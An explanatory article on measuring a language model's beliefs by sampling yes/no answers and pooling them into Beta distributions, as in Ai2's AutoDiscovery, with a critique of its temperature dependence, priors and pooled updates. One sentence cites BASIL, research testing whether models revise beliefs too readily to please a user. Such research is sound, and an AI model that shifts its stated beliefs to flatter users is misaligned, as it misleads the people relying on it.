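# Measuring a language model's beliefs by repeated yes/no sampling and Beta-Bernoulli updating

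## What the method measures and where it came from

Repeated yes/no sampling quantifies how strongly a language model leans towards a statement. (A language model is a program that continues text; given a question, it continues with an answer.) The experimenter asks the model many times whether the statement is true, counts the "true" answers, and turns the count into a probability distribution. The experimenter then shows the model some evidence, asks again, and treats the difference between the two results as a change in the model's belief. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as part of a system that searches datasets for findings that surprise a model.

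Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the method with data on hurricanes, their names and the deaths they caused. The hypothesis, H, is that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts how much property damage the storm does. The counts below are hypothetical, but the procedure and the direction of the result come from their paper.

AutoDiscovery sends the model 30 separate requests, each containing H and an instruction to judge it true or false in a fixed format. No request includes the answers to the others. Suppose 9 of the 30 answers are "true". The system converts these counts into a distribution called Beta(10, 22), which has a mean of 0.31 and is called the elicited prior. It then writes a Python program that tests H on the hurricane data, runs it, and sends 30 more requests that include the test results. This time 27 answers are "true". The system adds the new counts to the old ones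 and gets the elicited posterior, Beta(37, 25), which has a mean of 0.60. Because the mean has risen from below 0.5 to above it, the system records a "surprisal", its yes/no mark for a change of belief that counts as a surprise.

In this run, the share of "true" answers rose from 0.30 to 0.90, but the mean of the distribution rose only from 0.31 to 0.60 because the method adds the counts together. The measured change in belief therefore depends on choices like this one as well as on what the model wrote.

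### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, because software picks each piece of the answer partly at random. Without this variation, counting the answers would be pointless.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The software then uses a pseudo-random number generator to draw one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

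Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three tokens: "cat" with a score of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. At temperature 1, "cat" has a probability of 0.66. At 0.5 its probability rises to 0.86 (the paper gives a rougher 0.90), and at 2 it falls to 0.50. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be drawn and raising it makes that token less likely, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

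In AutoDiscovery, the model replies with a short record in which only one word can vary, either "true" or "false". If the model gives "true" a token probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, thirty requests should yield about 21 "true" answers. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-4o, their main model, at a temperature of 0.7, which would raise the probability to 0.77 and the expected count to about 23. Near temperature zero, the count would be 30 out of 30. The answer frequency therefore depends partly on the temperature, even when the model and hypothesis stay the same.

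Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer are harder to analyse, because each token of the reasoning is also a random draw and a different line of reasoning can lead to a different verdict. Experimenters also have less control over these models. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI's reasoning models do not support temperature or token log-probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues also tested one of these models, o4-mini, using 8 requests per batch instead of 30. For that model, experimenters can only count the written answers.

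### Coin flips and the Beta distribution

The step from counts to a distribution is textbook statistics. A Bernoulli trial is an experiment with two possible outcomes, such as a coin flip, where one outcome has probability θ and the other 1 − θ. The method treats each request to the model as a Bernoulli trial with "true" for heads. If θ stays the same throughout and no answer influences another, then a particular sequence with k "true" answers out of n has probability

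θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Nobody knows θ, though. The experimenter sees only the answers and has to work backwards, and the Beta distribution is a convenient way to express what the answers reveal. It spreads probability over all the values θ could take between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

θᵅ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹

*Probability & Statistics with Applications to Computing*, a set of University of Washington course notes, treats Beta(α, β) as what someone would believe about an unknown success rate θ after seeing α − 1 successes and β − 1 failures. Beta(1, 1) therefore represents having seen no data, and it is flat, meaning every value of θ is equally plausible. The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. Beta(4, 2) and Beta(40, 20) both have a mean of 0.67, but their standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.06.

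Bayes' rule governs how such a distribution should change when new information comes in. In its simplest form, for a hypothesis H and evidence E, it reads

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H given the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. Suppose the prior is 0.30 and a test result is six times as probable if H is true as if H is false. The result raises the odds of H from 3:7 to 18:7, so the posterior is 0.72.

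The same rule works for a whole distribution over θ. The updated density is the prior density times the probability of the observed answers, rescaled so that the total is 1. A Beta prior makes this calculation easy because combining it with Bernoulli outcomes always gives another Beta distribution, a property called conjugacy. Each "true" answer adds 1 to α, and each "false" adds 1 to β. For example, Beta(1, 1) has a constant density, so after three "true" answers and one "false", the updated density is proportional to θ³(1 − θ), which makes it Beta(4, 2).

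| Answer | Distribution afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| true | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 |
| true | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 |
| true | Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 |
| false | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 |

The order of the answers does not affect the result. *BONUS! Maximizing Surprise* (2021), a paper on contests played over several rounds, uses the same rule to model what an audience expects of a player, so two wins followed by a loss leave the audience with the same expectation as a loss followed by two wins. The final mean of 0.67 is lower than the observed share of 0.75 because the flat prior pulls it towards 0.5. Four answers also leave plenty of doubt, since Beta(4, 2) gives a probability of about 0.19 that θ is below one half.

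The word "prior" has two meanings in this method. The first is the experimenter's prior, Beta(1, 1), which represents a lack of knowledge before the model has answered anything. The second is the elicited prior, the experimenter's distribution after the first batch of answers, which is supposed to represent the model's own view of H before the evidence. The calculation is a sound estimate of how often this model, with this prompt and temperature, would answer "true", as long as the requests behave like flips of one coin. But Agarwal and colleagues define θ as the model's *belief* about whether the data support H. This assumes that the rate of "true" answers equals the degree of belief, and conjugacy does not justify that assumption.

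### From eye movements to hypotheses

The idea of measuring surprise as a change of belief comes from vision research and predates AutoDiscovery by two decades. Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, wanted a quantity that would predict where people look. They proposed that an observation is surprising to the extent that it changes the observer's beliefs, and measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the posterior equals the prior, the surprise is zero. They suggested a unit, the "wow", for a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

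This is different from saying that improbable events are surprising. Take a sensor reading that has a one-in-a-million chance under each of two rival hypotheses. It is a freak event, but it leaves the odds between the hypotheses where they were, so its Bayesian surprise is nil. Itti and Baldi's own example is a screen of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps producing new patterns and soon stops being surprising. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) keeps the two ideas apart as Bayesian surprise and Shannon surprise. (Confusingly, "surprisal" is the usual name for the Shannon kind, while in AutoDiscovery it means the yes/no mark described above.)

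To test the idea, Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and analysed about 10,000 gaze shifts. About 72% went to places that were more surprising than average by their measure, as did 84% of shifts to targets that all four viewers of a clip had chosen. The "observer" in their calculation was a family of simple statistical models of image patches. Because they had built these models, they could calculate the observer's prior and posterior directly.

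Users of a commercial language model can't look up the probability it assigns to a claim, such as one about hurricane names. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) mention in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* that they have only black-box access to the proprietary models they use, which means they can only send text and read the text that comes back. They needed a number for surprise because they wanted a system that would choose its own research questions. Earlier systems had chosen what to explore based on the variety of their hypotheses or a model's opinion of how interesting each one was. Agarwal and colleagues considered variety too weak a guide in so large a space of hypotheses, and interestingness too subjective. Repeated sampling gave them a substitute for the distributions that Itti and Baldi could compute.

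Majumder and Agarwal (2025) announced AutoDS (short for "Autonomous Discovery via Surprisal") in July 2025 on behalf of Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. The system was later renamed AutoDiscovery. A user supplies a dataset and a budget, say 500 hypotheses, but no research question. A group of language-model agents then proposes an experiment, states a hypothesis about its outcome, writes and runs the code, and checks whether the code followed the plan. The system samples beliefs before and after the experiment and passes the resulting surprisal to Monte Carlo tree search, which uses more of the budget on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises while still trying others.

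Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), which announced a hosted version, describes a run on breast cancer data that tested whether mutations in the gene TP53 are rarer than chance would predict among patients with mutations in another gene, PIK3CA. The model's mean belief in the hypothesis rose from 0.50 before the analysis to 0.82 after it, and oncologists working with Ai2 found the result striking. Ai2 (2026) reported in September that follow-up research, including laboratory work on tumour samples, had confirmed a different lead from the system, about immune activity in another form of breast cancer. These successes suggest that the search finds useful leads, but they are weak evidence about the belief numbers, because even a crude signal can help a search find useful leads.

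The authors also revised the method in February 2026. The model now chooses among five graded answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", instead of two, and the search uses the change in the mean rather than the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The method still samples many answers, scores them, and treats the scores as counts for a Beta distribution.

### What the evidence has to settle

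How much the resulting numbers mean depends partly on whether the answer frequency tracks a degree of belief. A model that takes H to be 70% probable might answer "true" 21 times out of 30, like a weighted coin. It might just as reasonably answer "true" all 30 times, because "true" is the better answer each time; a person who was 70% sure would probably do the same. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Smolin and Wilder put 16 differently framed questions and decisions to a range of models. For the most capable models, a single inferred number predicted the responses well, which supports talk of belief. But the stronger the model, the closer it came to switching its choice at a threshold, and counting yes/no answers from a model that behaves that way misses most of the information about its degree of belief.

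The update may be Bayesian only in name. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, but AutoDiscovery never specifies how probable the test results would be if H were true, or if it were false. The system just takes a second batch of answers and adds the counts. Checking a model's revisions against Bayes' rule requires problems where the correct posterior is known. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes this approach, comparing the probabilities elicited from a model with an exact Bayesian calculation.

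The remaining question is calibration, the agreement between probabilities and outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 will turn out to be true. A model's beliefs could be steady and well measured, meeting both of the other criteria, and still be wrong half the time. Someone who only wants to find what is surprising relative to a particular model's beliefs can ignore calibration, but it matters to someone looking for discoveries, because a badly calibrated model will lead the method to label results as surprising that any specialist would have expected.

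## From yes/no counts to a prior distribution

To elicit the prior, Agarwal and colleagues start with a short prompt, which they print in their appendix. They tell the model that it is "a belief distribution agent", show it the hypothesis, and instruct it to judge the hypothesis true or false in light of "the available evidence from prior experiments". The model must reply in JSON with a single field, `believes_hypothesis`, set to true or false.

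Parts of this wording fit the first stage poorly, because the model is given only the statement of H and has no experiments to weigh. The prompt also includes an instruction to reason carefully, but GPT-4o can't write out any reasoning because only one word of its reply can vary. Finally, the field's name refers to whether the model believes H, even though the instruction is about whether H is true.

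As already described, a batch is 30 requests at a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-4o and 8 requests for o4-mini. Most of the system's other agents, such as the one that writes the code, run at temperature 0. Response caching, which returns a stored reply when the same request is repeated, is off throughout. The requests in a batch are identical, so a cache would fill the batch with copies of one answer.

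If k of the n answers are "true", the elicited prior is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

and its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The two 1s come from the flat starting distribution, Beta(1, 1). The intervals below leave 2.5% of the probability on each side.

| Calls | "True" answers | Elicited prior | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | Beta(16, 16) | 0.500 | 0.331 to 0.669 |
| 30 | 24 | Beta(25, 7) | 0.781 | 0.625 to 0.904 |
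| 30 | 30 | Beta(31, 1) | 0.969 | 0.888 to 0.999 |
| 8 | 4 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.500 | 0.212 to 0.788 |
| 8 | 6 | Beta(7, 3) | 0.700 | 0.400 to 0.925 |
| 8 | 8 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.900 | 0.664 to 0.997 |

The unanimous case is easy to check by hand. Beta(31, 1) has a density proportional to θ³⁰, so the probability that θ lies below x is x³¹. Solving x³¹ = 0.025 gives 0.888, and solving x³¹ = 0.975 gives 0.999.

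Eight calls cannot produce a share of 0.8, so the table uses 6 out of 8, the nearest available. With n fixed at 8, the elicited prior is always one of nine distributions, and with n fixed at 30 it is one of 31. The smaller batch also pulls the mean further towards 0.5. If GPT-4o and o4-mini both answer "true" every time, GPT-4o gets a prior mean of 0.969 and o4-mini gets 0.900, only because GPT-4o is called 30 times and o4-mini 8 times.

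Small batches are noisy, too. Suppose the chance of a "true" answer is exactly 0.8. About 96% of batches of 30 would then contain between 20 and 28 "true" answers, giving a prior mean between 0.66 and 0.91. With 8 calls, about 94% of batches would contain 5 or more, giving a mean between 0.60 and 0.90. If the model is evenly divided, estimating the chance to within 0.05 takes roughly 380 calls. Even at 30 calls per batch and two batches per hypothesis, a run of 500 hypotheses needs 30,000 belief requests. In their June 2026 paper, Agarwal and colleagues list sampling variance among the limitations of their belief estimates.

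The Beta distribution at least describes this noise sensibly. The usual "plus or minus" formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives an interval of zero width when all 30 answers agree, even though the model's probability of answering yes is still uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models with small samples, recommends Bayesian intervals among the more reliable alternatives.

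### Where the count starts from

The flat Beta(1, 1) is one of three standard priors. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent results whether the experimenter works with θ or a transformation of it, such as the odds. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds nothing to the counts, so the mean after updating equals the observed share of yes answers. It isn't a true probability distribution, because its density, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), integrates to infinity.

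| Answers | Mean from uniform start | Mean from Jeffreys start | Mean from Haldane start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| 30 of 30 | 0.969 | 0.984 | undefined |
| 6 of 8 | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.900 | 0.944 | undefined |

The choice of starting prior hardly matters with 30 mixed answers, but it matters more when the answers are unanimous, as they often will be for a model that always gives its better answer. For 30 out of 30, switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior raises the lower end of the 95% interval from 0.888 to 0.920. The Haldane prior fails here because it gives Beta(30, 0), whose density still integrates to infinity, so a system can't use it to compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between prior and posterior.

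Choosing a flat prior also means assuming that a language model's chance of answering "true" is as likely to lie between 0.45 and 0.55 as between 0.90 and 1. If a model answers most questions the same way every time, the Jeffreys prior is more accurate. An experimenter with counts for a few thousand hypotheses could do better than either by fitting the prior to those counts.

### What θ is

Agarwal and colleagues use θ to stand for a belief, which they explain as a probability that some test may verify H. A test is a Python program that returns "supported" or "unsupported". They say the agent is uncertain about θ, and they represent this uncertainty with a Beta distribution. At least three different quantities fit part of this description, so they need separate names.

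Call the first one p. It is the chance that this model, given this prompt at this temperature, answers "true".

We write b for the model's degree of belief in H. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives b a testable meaning as the probability that drives the model's choices, so an observer who knew b would learn nothing more about whether H is true by watching what the model chose. The paper distinguishes b from any probability elicited by prompting, since the two may differ. Ai2 means b when it describes AutoDiscovery's prior as a belief that comes from the underlying model's world knowledge.

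Finally, let s be the rate at which tests would support H. Researchers could test the hurricane hypothesis in many reasonable ways: with or without a control for wind speed, with or without the most destructive storms, on raw damage figures or their logarithms. If 40% of these analyses came out in favour, s would be 0.40. This is the most natural way to make sense of a probability that H is "verifiable". (Taken literally, verification by *some* test would be a very low bar, because a determined programmer can find an analysis that supports almost anything.)

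These quantities differ in who could be uncertain about them. The experimenter is uncertain about p, having seen only 30 answers. Both the experimenter and the model could be uncertain about s, which is a fact about the data. But it is hard to see how the model could be uncertain about b. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, asks what it would mean to be 60% certain of being 70% certain, if a probability stands for a person's state of certainty and the person has only one such state at a time. A distribution over a frequency doesn't raise this problem. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, treats that case separately, with frequencies at the lower level and degrees of belief at the upper one, though he argues that even there an ordinary joint distribution can serve the same purpose.

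### Which of these the counts measure

The calculation uses the binomial model, which multiplies the coin-flip formula θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ by C(n, k), the number of orders in which the answers could have arrived. The formula requires θ to be the probability that a single call returns "true", which is the definition of p. Because the software uses the same model, prompt and settings for every request and makes a separate random draw each time, the formula describes p by construction, leaving aside any dependence between samples. Keeling and Street (2024) similarly point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that, with ordinary random sampling, the frequencies of one-token answers converge on the model's token probabilities.

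Getting from p to b takes a further assumption about how the model turns a belief into an answer. Write this as p = g(b), where g is a rule that gives the chance of saying "true" for each degree of belief. The probability of the counts then becomes

P(k | b) = C(n, k) g(b)ᵏ (1 − g(b))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

AutoDiscovery's formula gives the correct distribution for b only if g(b) = b, meaning that a model with a 70% belief says "true" 70% of the time. Suppose instead that the model says "true" whenever b is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise. Thirty "true" answers then show only that b is above 0.5. Starting from a flat distribution, the correct distribution for b is flat between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, and three thousand more calls would not change it. The formula gives Beta(31, 1), with a mean of 0.97.

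Temperature is a problem for g(b) = b even if the model behaves like a weighted coin. The share of "true" answers changes with the temperature, which the user picks, while any beliefs the model has are presumably encoded in its weights and don't change with it. So for any belief other than 0, 0.5 or 1, at most one temperature can make the share equal the belief. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice, provided that the software samples from all the tokens rather than only the most likely few. But they know of no mechanism that would make the answers reflect the belief even at that temperature.

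There is also direct evidence that language models are poor at producing random answers in set proportions. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3, an open-weight model, answered 42 every time when it had to pick a number uniformly from 1 to 100 without reasoning first. AutoDiscovery's task is different because it never asks for randomness, but the result still makes g(b) = b harder to assume, since a model that can't follow proportions given in the prompt has no obvious way to answer in proportions that match its own belief.

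The binomial formula would apply to s only if each trial were a test of H on the data, with "supported" in place of "true". If an experimenter ran 30 varied analyses of the hurricane data and 9 supported H, Beta(10, 22) would be a reasonable distribution for s, provided the analyses were a fair and independent sample of the possible ones. Thirty calls to a model involve no analyses, so the answers can stand in for test results only if, for each hypothesis, the model answers "true" at the same rate that tests would support the hypothesis. This assumption is hard to justify for AutoDiscovery, because its purpose is to find cases where the assumption fails, in which the model rejects a hypothesis that the data support, or the reverse.

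### Why more calls make the Beta narrower

The mean of the elicited prior gets most of the attention, but its width matters as well, because it is supposed to show how firmly the model holds its view. If m is the mean, the variance is

m(1 − m)/(n + 3)

The distribution depends only on the count of "true" answers and the number of calls. If the share of "true" answers stays at 0.8, the 95% interval for p runs from 0.63 to 0.90 with 30 calls, from 0.75 to 0.84 with 300, and from 0.79 to 0.81 with 3,000. The interval narrows because the experimenter has learned more about p. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and it has received no new information about hurricanes.

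The width of the prior therefore can't distinguish balanced evidence from a lack of evidence. A model may have absorbed dozens of studies on a question, half of them on each side, or it may know nothing about the question. If it answers "true" 15 times out of 30, the elicited prior is Beta(16, 16) in either case. Agarwal and colleagues address this problem in their February 2026 revision. They say that balanced evidence should produce a narrow distribution around 0.5 and a lack of evidence a wide one. To achieve this, they let the model decline to answer, so the number of usable answers varies between hypotheses.

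Pearl explains what the width of a belief could mean by comparing an ordinary coin with one made in a crooked gambler's basement. The gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and a rational person would accept the same bets on either. But if the gambler confesses to loading the coin towards heads, the estimate for that coin rises from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas no comparable discovery is likely for the ordinary coin. On this view, confidence in a probability depends on how far it would move if certain other facts came to light. Pearl's numbers give the gambler's coin a standard deviation of about 0.045, which is calculated from the possible facts and their probabilities, and asking the same person for an estimate thirty times would reveal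 nothing about it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, similarly distinguish the content of a belief, which is the prediction it gives now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both lead to a prediction of 0.5, but the next toss should move the first prediction much more than the second. They measured weight by giving nine open-weight models information about a coin, either as a list of tosses or as a summary of the totals, then adding new tosses and recording how far the models' estimates moved. An ideal Bayesian would give 64 tosses a weight of 64 in either form. The models gave them a weight of between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a summary. When the models first reasoned and wrote out the counts, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

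A Beta distribution built from n answers has the weight of n observations added to a flat prior, which is 30 observations for GPT-4o and 8 for o4-mini. AutoDiscovery chooses n for each model in advance and uses it for every hypothesis. Li and colleagues found that weight can vary a great deal even when the underlying evidence is the same, so there is little reason to expect one value to suit every hypothesis in a dataset.

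Other uses of the Beta distribution tie its width to something outside the measuring procedure. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses one to describe how confident a piece of text sounds to different readers. α + β is large when the readers agree and small when they interpret the same words differently. Recruiting more readers won't narrow the distribution if they really do disagree, whereas in AutoDiscovery more calls to the model always narrow it.

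### Reading the chance from token probabilities

Some providers return the model's token probabilities along with its reply. When the model answers without reasoning first, the experimenter can calculate p from these instead of sampling repeatedly. At the point in the reply where "true" or "false" appears, p is the probability of "true" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "true" and "false".

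The JSON format helps here. Keeling and Street point out that a model can affirm an ordinary question with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", which makes it unclear whose probabilities to add up. They also note that replies such as "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes of their own, with no obvious place in the total. With only two permitted words, p is well defined. (Whether it equals b is still open, since the format has removed the option of saying "probably" without showing what the model would have meant by it.)

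The probabilities need adjusting if they refer to temperature 1 and the sampling uses another temperature. Suppose they are 0.725 for "true" and 0.275 for "false", which makes the odds 2.64 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at 0.7 they become 4 to 1 and p is 0.80. A single call thus gives the value that 30 samples would have estimated with an interval 0.28 wide. Once p is known, the Beta distribution over p shrinks to a single point. The model's view of H has not changed, so the spread in Beta(25, 7) reflected only sampling error.

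*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) applies the direct approach to models that grade other models' work, using the whole distribution over scores instead of one sampled score. It also reports that the distribution often becomes sharper after the model writes out its reasoning. That reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the token probability reflects only one particular line of reasoning.

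The overall chance of a "true" answer is then a sum over everything the model might have written beforehand:

P("true" | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P("true" | prompt, reasoning)

Suppose 70% of the possible lines of reasoning lead to a 0.99 probability of "true", and the other 30% lead to 0.01. The overall chance is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01, or about 0.70. An experimenter who read the token probability from a single reply would see either 0.99 or 0.01. Switching the reasoning off doesn't solve the problem, because the probability a model gives without thinking is a different quantity from this sum, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes.

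Researchers cannot add up every possible line of reasoning, so they sample. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stop a model partway through its reasoning, let it continue several times, and count the final answers. AutoDiscovery also counts final answers, but samples each reply from the beginning. It does this with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the reasoning model that Agarwal and colleagues used to elicit beliefs in June 2026.

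## The update after the evidence is shown

After the second batch of n requests, which includes the test results, Agarwal and colleagues combine the old and new answers in one distribution. If k_prior is the number of "true" answers before the evidence and k_post the number after it, the elicited posterior is

Beta(1 + k_prior + k_post, 1 + (n − k_prior) + (n − k_post))

This pooled update is the coin-flip rule applied a second time, with the elicited prior in place of the flat starting distribution.

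Take a hypothesis that GPT-4o calls true in 24 of 30 answers, and in only 3 of 30 after seeing a test that went against it. The elicited prior is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78. The elicited posterior is Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45. The share of "true" answers has dropped by 70 percentage points and the mean by only 33, because the pooled mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = [(n + 2) × prior mean + n × later share] / (2n + 2)

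With 30 calls per batch, the prior mean gets 52% of the weight and the share of yes answers in the later batch gets 48%. The updated mean is therefore always a little less than halfway from the prior mean to the later share.

### Two other rules for the same answers

The simplest alternative is to discard the first batch when forming the posterior. Adding three "true" answers out of 30 to a flat Beta(1, 1) prior gives Beta(4, 28), with a mean of 0.125. This treats the later answers as the model's complete view of H, reflecting both its earlier knowledge and the test results.

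Another option is to apply Bayes' rule to H itself, which requires likelihoods. The experimenter could ask the model how probable a result like this one would be if H were true, and how probable if H were false. Say the answers are 0.1 and 0.6. Starting from the prior mean of 0.78, the posterior is

(0.1 × 0.78) / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.22) = 0.37

| Rule | Result | Mean or probability |
|---|---|---|
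| Pooled update | Beta(28, 34) | 0.45 |
| Later answers only | Beta(4, 28) | 0.125 |
| Bayes' rule with elicited likelihoods | one probability for H | 0.37 |

All three end up below 0.5, but by very different amounts. Only the last uses a number for how strongly the test result favours one side, and that number also comes from the model, so it may be inaccurate.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that forecasts yes/no events by searching the web. After each search, the model gives a new probability based on its previous one and a written summary of the evidence so far. When Murphy replaced this step with an explicit Bayesian calculation, using likelihoods estimated by the model, the forecasts became less accurate.

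Elicited probabilities may also be inconsistent with each other. If a model gives H a probability of 0.8, the evidence a probability of 0.6 if H is true, and the evidence a probability of 0.4 overall, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1. *BASIL* (2025), which tests whether models revise their beliefs too readily to please a user, calculates a Bayesian posterior from a model's estimates and compares it with the model's stated posterior. It derives the overall probability of the evidence from the other estimates and clips the calculated posterior to between 0 and 1.

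So elicited likelihoods aren't a ready-made replacement for pooling, even though pooling has no likelihood in it at all.

### One θ for two prompts

Adding the batches together is correct if a single θ produced all 60 answers. If θ is p, the chance that the model answers "true" to a given prompt, adding them is not correct in general, because showing the evidence changes the prompt, and the experiment is meant to test whether that changes p.

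In the example, the assumption is plainly false. If one coin had produced 27 heads in 60 flips, the chance of a split as uneven as 24 in one half and 3 in the other would be less than one in ten million. Beta(28, 34) puts 95% of its probability between about 0.33 and 0.57, which excludes both of the model's observed rates, 0.80 and 0.10.

The order of the batches doesn't affect the posterior either. A model that says "true" 3 times before the evidence and 24 times after it also gets Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45, even though the evidence moved one model away from H and the other toward it. Ignoring order is sensible for repeated flips of one coin, but strange for a measure of what a model believes *after* seeing evidence.

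Pooling describes the answers well when the evidence has no effect. If each batch has 24 "true" answers, the posterior is Beta(49, 13), and the mean barely moves, from 0.78 to 0.79. But the standard deviation falls from 0.072 to 0.051 because the experimenter has twice as many answers. A measure that compares whole distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, counts this narrowing as a change of belief.

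Pooling the two batches overcounts the evidence even if θ is defined as something that stays the same when the prompt changes, such as the rate s at which reasonable tests would support H. Under this definition, the first batch is a guess about s and the second batch gives new evidence about it. But AutoDiscovery has run only one test, and all 30 answers in the second batch are reactions to that test. If the test came out "unsupported", a Beta distribution for s should gain one failure, going from Beta(25, 7) to Beta(25, 8), with a mean of 0.76. The pooled update instead adds 27 failures and 3 successes.

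### Counting prior knowledge twice

The same model answers both batches, and its weights still contain the same information about the subject. Unless the model disregards that information, its answers in the second batch already reflect it. Pooling them with the first batch then counts the prior twice.

For example, suppose an ideal model has a belief of exactly 0.80 in H and answers "true" at a rate equal to its belief. If the test result is six times as probable when H is false as when H is true, Bayes' rule takes the odds on H from 4:1 to 4:6, a probability of 0.40. (The earlier figure of 0.37 started from the prior mean of 0.78.) The model makes this update and answers "true" 12 times out of 30. The later answers alone give about the right result, but pooling them with the earlier answers gives Beta(37, 25), with a mean of 0.60. The pooled estimate therefore suggests that the model still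 favours H, although its belief has correctly fallen to 0.40.

Real models seem to fall somewhere between keeping all of their prior and keeping none. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recorded how probable a model found various answers to a problem, then showed it a proposed answer and measured the probabilities again. In one of their examples the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. They describe the result on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where Bayes' rule becomes addition:

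log-odds after = c × log-odds before + effect of the evidence

A Bayesian has c = 1, since the prior counts once and in full. Kawada and Kellis tested nine models on arithmetic problems and found values of c between 0.20 and 0.65 in all of them, so the models gave their prior some weight, but less than a Bayesian would. They gave it more weight when a user proposed an answer than when a tool reported the same number. This may matter for AutoDiscovery, where the evidence is the output of a program.

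These values come from a different task, but they show roughly how pooling affects a model that keeps part of its prior. The table reuses the belief of 0.80 and the evidence that favours "false" by six to one. The model is assumed to weigh the evidence itself correctly and to answer "true" at a rate equal to its belief. The correct updated belief is 0.40 in every row.

| Weight on the prior (c) | Later share of "true" | Pooled mean |
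|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The later answers on their own show too large an update in every row but the last. Pooling overcorrects in every row, and the error grows as the model's own updating becomes more Bayesian.

The top row is the case for which Agarwal and colleagues designed the rule. A model with c = 0 loses its prior completely when it sees evidence, so something has to restore it. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying odds, whereas pooling takes an average. The difference is largest when the prior and the evidence agree. If a model has a prior of 0.80, and the evidence alone would take an undecided observer to 0.80, the model has two independent reasons for the same belief. Multiplying their odds, 4 × 4, gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The pooled mean is 0.79. An average can't be higher than both of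 the numbers that go into it, so under pooling, confirming evidence of moderate strength can never make a moderately confident model more confident.

### Calls in place of data

Under Bayes' rule, strong enough evidence can overturn any prior short of certainty. A result a hundred times as probable under "false" as under "true" would take the running example from 0.78 to 0.03. The pooled update can lower the mean only to 0.40, even if all 30 later answers are "false", and it gives that same mean whether the evidence behind those answers is decisive or merely persuasive.

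The limit is most striking for a model that agrees with H every time before seeing the evidence. If its 30 "true" answers all become "false", the distribution goes from Beta(31, 1) to Beta(31, 31), which has a mean of 0.5. AutoDiscovery's original surprisal criterion requires the mean to reach or cross 0.5, so when the prior mean is above 0.5, k_prior + k_post must be no more than n. This model therefore meets the criterion only if it never answers "true" after seeing the evidence.

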